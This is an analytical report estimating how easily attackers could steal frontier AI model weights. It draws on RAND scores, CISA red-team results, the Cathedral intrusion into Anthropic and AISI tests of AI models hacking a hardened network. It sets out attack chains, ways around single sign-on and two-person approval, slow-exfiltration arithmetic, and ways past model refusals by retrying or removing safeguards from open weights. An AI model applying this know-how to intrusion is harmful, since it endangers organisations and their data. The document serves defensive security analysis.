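RAND's scores include the chance of getting into a network, so results from inside a network need adjusting before they can be compared with those scores. For OC2, this means multiplying them by 0.5, the rough chance of getting in by phishing during a short test. An OC3 attacker has months and is almost certain to get in, so the internal result needs almost no adjustment.

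The top six vectors in the table are those that the RVAs inform directly. They inform the other eight only weakly.

| Vector | RAND's scores, OC1 to OC5 | Closest evidence | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | Phishing worked at about half of organisations in short tests | Supports OC2; leaves OC3 open |
| Exposed credentials | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | Leaked or default logins worked at half of the Coast Guard's hosts in 2023 | Supports OC2 |
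| Guessing and cracking passwords | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | The Coast Guard cracked some hashes in 89% of assessments | Raises OC2 and OC3, tentatively |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | Credential dumping worked at 89% of hosts in fiscal 2019 | Supports OC2 and OC3 |
| Incorrect configuration | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | Name-resolution poisoning worked at 68% of hosts in fiscal 2019 | Raises OC3 and above, if such settings count |
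| Flaws with an available patch | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | Internet-facing flaws worked at no more than 22% of hosts in fiscal 2023 | Leaves open; suggests less for OC2 |
| Known flaws without a full patch | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | CISA's charts don't separate these from other flaws | Leaves open |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | Teams took data from shared drives at no more than 61% of hosts in fiscal 2023 | Leaves open |
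| Less secure ways of logging in | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | The Coast Guard got around the second factor at about half of hosts that had one in 2024 | Leaves open |
| Secrets that undermine a protocol | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | A red team copied the secret behind a domain's login tickets | May raise OC3 |
| Planting portable devices | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | Two recorded successes in fiscal 2023 | Leaves open |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Internal tests show what an insider could reach | Leaves open |
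| Extortion | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | As for bribes | Leaves open |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | As for bribes | Leaves open |

For social engineering, RAND gives an OC2 attacker a 60% to 80% chance of success, while the RVA result of about 50% comes from a shorter test. An attacker that gets into half of all organisations in the first week needs to get into only a fifth of the rest in later weeks to reach 60%. RAND gives OC3 more than 80%, which is harder to check. Phishing gave CISA's red teams a lasting foothold at three of five organisations, but five selected cases can't confirm or refute that estimate.

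At the healthcare organisation, 12 people typed their passwords into a fake page, but RAND would score that as a failure because the team couldn't use any of the passwords.

For exposed credentials, the Coast Guard's 50% is in the middle of RAND's 40% to 60% range for OC2. Some of those credentials were manufacturers' default logins, which RAND might class as a configuration error, but a thief could use them either way.

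The case for a higher rating is strongest for password cracking. Multiplying the Coast Guard's 89% by 0.5 gives about 45%, which would raise OC2's score from RAND's 2 to a 3. For OC3, with a foothold nearly certain, the score would rise from 3 to 5. But the 89% counts every assessment in which the team cracked a hash, even if the account had no useful access. If only half of those assessments gave the team a useful account, both scores would return to RAND's.

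Organisations that receive RVAs may also be less well protected than the hypothetical organisation RAND considers. RAND includes multi-factor authentication and good password practice in SL1, but only 44% of the organisations the Coast Guard tested in 2023 had multi-factor authentication. This difference may explain part of any apparent underestimate by RAND. At the multi-site operator, which had strong service-account passwords, CISA's red team cracked none of 610 password hashes.

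The evidence on expanding access agrees well with RAND's scores. In fiscal 2019, credential dumping worked at 89% of host organizations, and at most of these the teams had administrator rights on at least one machine. Multiplying the 89% by 0.5 gives a score of 3 for OC2, and using the full 89% gives a 5 for OC3, the same scores as RAND's.

RAND scores incorrect configuration no higher than 3, even for OC5, which seems low. An attacker with a foothold could use name-resolution poisoning at 68% of the organisations CISA tested in fiscal 2019, and that is only one of many insecure settings. RAND may have meant something narrower, since its example, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat, is a database accidentally left open. If the vector also includes risky Windows settings, the score for OC3 and above should be at least 4.

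Known flaws are the only route for which the RVA results suggest a lower rating than RAND's. RAND gives OC2 a 60% to 80% chance of success with flaws that have a patch, but the RVA teams got in through internet-facing flaws at no more than 22% of hosts and used few exploits once inside. These results are weak grounds for lowering the rating, because the teams showed restraint and had a deadline, and exploited flaws play a much larger part in real break-ins.

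The findings bear only weakly on some routes. CISA's red team at the multi-site operator copied the secret behind the domain's login tickets, and anyone with domain control can do the same. If domain control is as common as it seems, RAND's score of 2 for OC3 is too low. But RAND's examples are break-ins at companies that issue certificates for the whole internet, which are much harder targets.

CISA lists two kinds of planted device under initial access in fiscal 2023, added hardware and infected removable media, at 0.31% each, which is consistent with one success for each. RAND gives OC3 attackers a 4 for this route and mentions a $180 USB cable that can take full control of a computer. CISA's low figures don't contradict RAND's score, because planting devices isn't among the five services CISA offers in an RVA, so its teams probably seldom tried it.

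The internal week of CISA's assessments gives some idea of how much damage a bribed employee could do, but not of how easily an attacker could find an employee who would take a bribe. An employee who already works with the weights wouldn't need most of the techniques in CISA's charts.

### Vectors that the RVAs don't test

The RVA results provide almost no evidence about the other 24 vectors. The table groups them and gives the range of RAND's scores in each group.

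| Group | Vectors | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previously unknown software flaws | 2 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Flaws and back doors in the access control system | 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Isolated networks, side channels and wiretaps | 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Physical entry and attacks on hardware | 6 | 1 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
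| Supply chain | 3 | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Pressure on the organisation, or access it approved | 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 3 | 5 |

Side channels are unintended signals, such as the radio waves a computer gives off, that an attacker can use to reconstruct secret data. The attacks specific to AI include extracting information about the weights from a model's answers and getting a model to run the attacker's code.

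The lack of evidence matters little for weak attackers but a great deal for strong ones. The next table shows how many attack vectors RAND scores at 3 or more, meaning at least a 40% chance of success.

| Class | Vectors scored 3 or more | Informed directly | Informed weakly | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| OC3 | 19 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| OC4 | 29 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
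| OC5 | 36 | 6 | 8 | 22 |

The RVAs test nearly all the attack vectors that are likely to work for an OC2 attacker, but only a sixth of those likely to work for an OC5 attacker. Nine vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for a state (RAND's text counts eight). The RVAs provide evidence on only one of these nine, placing a candidate in a job, and that evidence is weak.

Counting vectors doesn't show which ones a state would choose. A state that can get in with a phishing email has no reason to use up a secret exploit, so on a poorly defended network, the six vectors that the findings bear on directly could account for most of a state's successes too. The untested vectors become important once a defender has blocked the easier ones.

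### A chain of four probabilities

RAND scores each vector separately and leaves aside how attackers combine them. To steal weights over a network, an attacker has to get through several steps in a row. Let *F* be a foothold, *D* domain control, *W* access to the weights, and *R* the removal of the weights without being stopped. The chance that all four happen is

P(theft) = P(F) × P(D | F) × P(W | F, D) × P(R | F, D, W).

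The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only to organisations where the attacker has completed the earlier steps. Ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps against half of all companies, and a 10% chance against the other half. The average at each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. But the attacker would complete all four steps at (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2, or about 33%, of companies, because companies that fail at one step tend to fail at the next.

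The table gives two ranges for each step at an ordinary company, one for a short attack by a team like CISA's and one for an attack lasting months.

| Step | Short attack | Attack lasting months |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Domain control, given a foothold | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Access to the weights, given domain control | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Removal, given access | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
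| All four | 0.002 to 0.51 | 0.004 to 0.73 |

The range for a foothold in a short attack comes from CISA's and the Coast Guard's phishing results. The range for an attack lasting months is a judgement about how much persistence adds.

The range for domain control is the earlier estimate for a team that starts inside. The chance of domain control given a foothold is slightly different, because the earlier estimate includes organisations that kept the team out. If outsiders can enter half of all organisations, and 20% to 50% of all organisations would fail both tests, as estimated earlier, that chance could be from 40% to 100%. It is probably above 70%, because weaknesses tend to occur together, though alert defenders like the water utility's would lower it.

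The RVA charts offer almost no evidence about access to the weights, because they don't show whether a team reached any particular file. CISA's red teams reached at least some sensitive systems at four of the five organisations, but a thief needs to reach one specific system. At the multi-site operator, the team reached neither of its two targets in three months. A probability range of 0.1 to 0.9 for reaching the weights excludes only near-impossibility and near-certainty.

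The last step, exfiltration, is just as uncertain, because RAND doesn't list it as a separate vector and so gives it no expert score. RAND notes that frontier models run to terabytes, which makes theft easier to detect or prevent. In CISA's fiscal 2023 data, "data transfer size limits", which means sending data in pieces small enough to avoid attention, accounted for 4.07% of exfiltration successes, consistent with five of 123. The teams had little need for this technique, since they weren't trying to take much data.

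An attacker with enough time could send the weights out slowly. The faulty tool at the federal agency sent 8 gigabytes in an afternoon without setting off an alarm. If that transfer took six hours, the same rate kept up day and night would move a terabyte in about a month. Volt Typhoon stayed in the water utility's network for nine months. But nobody has shown that a leak of that size would go unnoticed for a month, and an organisation could make the transfer take much longer by limiting outgoing traffic.

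The estimated chance that a short attack succeeds ranges from 0.2% to 51%, a factor of about 250. Most of that spread comes from the last two steps. The chance of completing the first two is between 20% and 63%, a factor of about three, while the chance of completing the last two is between 1% and 81%, a factor of 81. Even if CISA published exact rates for footholds and domain control, the estimate would still range over a factor of 81.

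An attack lasting months has a 40% to 90% chance of succeeding at the first two steps, so a company with ordinary defences should expect a patient attacker to have a good chance of controlling its domain. If that happens, the safety of a valuable file depends mainly on what separates it from the domain and from the internet.

The chain also covers only one way of stealing weights. At the healthcare organisation, one of CISA's five routes led to sensitive information without domain control, and a bribed researcher or a compromised supplier could skip several steps. The middle of each range gives the chain roughly a 10% chance of success in a short attack. If all other routes together have an independent 20% chance, the total is 1 − (0.90 × 0.80), or about 28%. The 20% is invented, and the real figure could be much higher for OC4 and OC5, but the RVA results can't show by how much.

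## Would the results hold at an AI laboratory?

CISA's teams tested organisations such as hospitals, ports and government agencies, which keep many of their valuable files on Windows machines in a single domain. A frontier AI laboratory also has office systems for email, payroll and sales, but it usually keeps its model weights on clusters of Linux servers with AI chips, often rented from a cloud company. The findings about phishing and stolen passwords probably apply to the office systems. How far they apply to the weights depends on how those systems are connected to the clusters.

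### How far would control of the office network reach?

A cloud company has its own permissions system, separate from Active Directory. A customer can, for example, let only the training software read the folder of weights. By default, a Windows domain administrator has no rights in the cloud system, and the password hashes in Active Directory don't give access to it.

Some laboratories may have no Windows domain at all, since a young company can buy its login service from a cloud provider. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, considers a network entirely on a company's own premises "unusual today". At a company without a domain, the equivalent of domain control is administrator control of the login service. The earlier estimate of how often a team inside the network takes over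 the domain doesn't apply there, because Kerberoasting, pass the hash and name-resolution poisoning are attacks on Windows networks.

If a laboratory has a domain, an intruder who controls it could still reach the cluster in at least three ways. One is through single sign-on, which lets staff use many services with one login. When an engineer opens the cloud company's control page, the page sends the browser to the laboratory's login service, which checks the password and second factor and returns a signed statement of who the engineer is. The cloud company accepts any statement with a valid signature, so an intruder who steals the signing key can forge one for anyone, without a password or second factor. The intruder can also add an account to the group that manages the cluster if the login service copies its users and groups from Active Directory. The laboratory can close this route by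 giving cluster administrators separate accounts that no office system controls.

An attacker could also reach the weights through the laptops of engineers who have access to them, since whoever controls the domain can take over any computer that belongs to it. A hardware login key defeats a fake login page, but it doesn't protect a session that the engineer has already opened. CISA's red team took over an open session this way at the federal agency.

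The third way is code deployment. Engineers send changes to a shared repository, and an automatic system builds the software and installs it on the cluster. Programs that train or run a model have to read its weights, so a few malicious lines in one of them would have the same access. The intruder needs an account that can submit code and a way past whoever reviews it.

An attacker needs only one open route. If each of the three were open at 30% of laboratories, independently of the others, at least one would be open at about 66% of laboratories (1 − 0.7³). The 30% is invented, and nobody has published a real figure.

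Moving the weights to the cloud also makes new mistakes possible. AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud systems for insecure settings and found some within a limited time. Its systems hold AI research, so they probably resemble a laboratory's more than a hospital's domain does.

### What do laboratories say they do?

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for its newest model. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a list of approved programs for staff computers. It also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The following month OpenAI wrote that it protected its models with access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and controls on outgoing traffic.

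Two-person approval works best against a bribed employee, who would have to recruit a colleague. It may do much less against an intruder who controls the login service and can pose as both people. The second approval helps against that intruder only if it depends on something outside the login service, such as a hardware key that the service's administrators can't replace.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic claimed to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It explicitly excluded state operations that specifically target Anthropic, a small number of state-backed groups able to develop their own exploits, and sophisticated insiders. In RAND's terms, these exclusions cover OC4, OC5 and part of OC3. The RVAs provide the least evidence about these same attackers, so neither the assessments nor Anthropic's claims offer much reassurance about them.

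OpenAI's more recent statement is less specific. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability had reached the company's "Critical" level.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and a list of controls is weak evidence of how an actual attack would go, as the Coast Guard showed when it got past multi-factor authentication.

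### How long would it take to copy the weights?

The RVAs did not really test the limit on outgoing traffic, because CISA's teams avoided taking much data. Copying *S* bytes at *r* bits per second takes 8*S*/*r* seconds. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example is one terabyte, so *S* is 10¹².

| Rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
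| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Limiting transfers to the lowest rate could hold up someone stealing weights for three months, but a 10-megabyte document would still get out in 80 seconds.

Even 93 days may not be long enough to detect a spy, since spies in Mandiant's investigations went undetected for a median of 122 days. A thief could also halve the copying time by storing each parameter in half a byte, though this would make the model somewhat worse. The limit has to cover the whole cluster, because if it applied to each server separately, a thief copying from 100 servers at once would need less than a day.

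A laboratory that sells access to its model can't limit all traffic to one megabit per second. If it sends 10,000 answers a second, each of four kilobytes, it sends 40 megabytes a second, or a terabyte about every seven hours. An intruder who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need 29 days to steal a terabyte. The laboratory can make this harder by sending all answers through a gateway that limits how much each customer receives, and by blocking every other connection from the servers that hold the weights.

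### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into internal systems at Anthropic. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents found ways into sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that they exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses.

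The startup Cathedral says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours while working under the company's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. The researchers reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Cathedral was founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and sells AI security tools to government and business. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the details in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

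Anthropic confirmed that they had reached a limited part of those systems, including some business contact details and basic account records. It said they had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days attacking the company's own software without success, then turned to the outside suppliers' tools. If so, the 12 hours don't include those days of work.

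The two companies disagree about what the break-in means. Cathedral wrote that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should take the break-in as a warning. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules, and not fully disclosed what it had done inside. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have a commercial interest in their version. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post. He thought the researchers had found serious problems, common at companies that connect outside applications to their own systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

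An RVA would probably have missed this way in, since assessment teams normally can't attack a host's suppliers. A laboratory could do well in an RVA and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

The intrusion is also only weak evidence that the weights were safe. A team that keeps its access to a minimum has no reason to try to reach them, and none of these accounts describes an attempt. Conversations among staff about advanced models could help a real thief learn who manages the weights and where they are stored.

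Anthropic's response is more encouraging. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. That was too late to protect pay records and chat messages, which are small enough to copy quickly. But if transfers of weights were limited to 10 megabits per second, a thief could copy only about 108 gigabytes in a full day, roughly a tenth of the model in the example.

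### AI models against a hardened network

Cathedral's use of AI agents raises the question of how much skill an attacker still needs. In April 2026 the best model AISI had tested, Claude Mythos Preview, took over a small, weakly defended simulated network in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours.

Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, a much harder network in which nobody had planted a way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the work of creating and hardening the network lasted five months. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts succeeded, as did all 11 of GPT-6 Astra's that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

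Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz describes three separate Active Directory networks for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. The defences included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for powerful administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Several of these would have blocked routes that CISA's teams used elsewhere.

The models had to obtain the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account, which amounts to domain control. Without being told how, they worked out possible weaknesses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

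The starting point was close to that of CISA's internal test at the healthcare organisation, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| | Healthcare RVA, internal week | Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Network connection, no domain account | The same, with extra reach because of a router error |
| Network | Real, with weak passwords and settings | Simulated and hardened, with no real users |
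| Defenders | Noticed some of the activity | Automated protection only |
| Domain control | By four routes within a week | In a median of 15.4 hours |

The router error let the models reach protected internal services and domain controllers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test was therefore more like the internal week of an RVA than the external week, and its result is little evidence about breaking in from outside.

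Other conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials in memory, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked recent patches.

Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. This is a serious limitation, though perhaps less serious than it sounds, since the multi-site operator's defenders never noticed CISA's red team in the covert phase. Defenders of real networks have also missed AI intruders. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations during security tests, and two of the three told Anthropic they had not detected it.

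Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), but that rate applies only to the one network attacked in every run. The RVAs are better evidence of how common weaknesses are, because they cover hundreds of different networks, each tested once or a few times. Zero Energy better shows what a cheap attacker can do on a network with fewer weaknesses.

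### Which attackers gain the most?

RAND's budget for an amateur attacker (OC1) would pay for five attempts like those on Zero Energy, at $168 each, and its budget for OC2 would pay for 59. An amateur could then attack with the skill of an RVA team, which is closest to OC2.

On the six vectors that the RVAs inform directly, moving from an amateur to OC2 raises three of RAND's scores by one point and leaves the other three unchanged. Moving from OC2 to OC3 makes more difference, raising five of the six scores and taking the one for expanding illegitimate access from 3 to 5. The models' work on Zero Energy, which included original research, looks more like that of OC3's experienced professionals than that of one generalist.

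Anthropic was already describing something like this in 2025. Smith (2025) quotes its statement that attackers could now use AI agents to do "the work of entire teams of experienced hackers", and that groups with less experience and money could potentially carry out large attacks. But easier access to hacking skill provides only part of OC3's capability. It doesn't provide an employee with access to the weights or someone to plant a device in the office, and several of the vectors on which OC3 scores well require one or the other.

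An attacker who uses an AI model also has to get past its refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 10 times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting at least one answer from GPT-6 Astra. One answer would not be enough for an attack that runs for 15 hours, though, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

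Models with public weights avoid that obstacle, because whoever runs them can remove the safeguards. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests on the easier network, such models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. If the gap stayed the same, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

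Price is unlikely to be the obstacle by then. A run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost AISI about $46 with one open model and $1.19 with another. At those prices, the 73.1 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would cost about $34 or 87 cents. Better software around a model can also make up for weakness in the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished a test on a live network at first, but a cheap program that guided the other models closed the gap.

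The best models still fail against some targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. A laboratory that made the few systems around its weights as hard to breach as the targets in that category might keep such models out, at least for now.

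So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks more common. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers issued patches at record rates between June and September 2026, but that there was no sign yet of a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Most of the AI models that reached real systems during that summer's security tests got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The weaknesses that CISA's teams found year after year matter more when attacks take little effort, because attackers can then search many more networks for them.

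AI speeds up the copying of weights much less than it speeds up the break-in. If outbound transfers were limited to 10 megabits per second, a model that takes over a domain in 15 hours would still need more than nine days to copy out a terabyte, unless it could also lift the limit. Whoever manages the limit should therefore use accounts and machines that can't be controlled from the office network or by the cluster's ordinary administrators.
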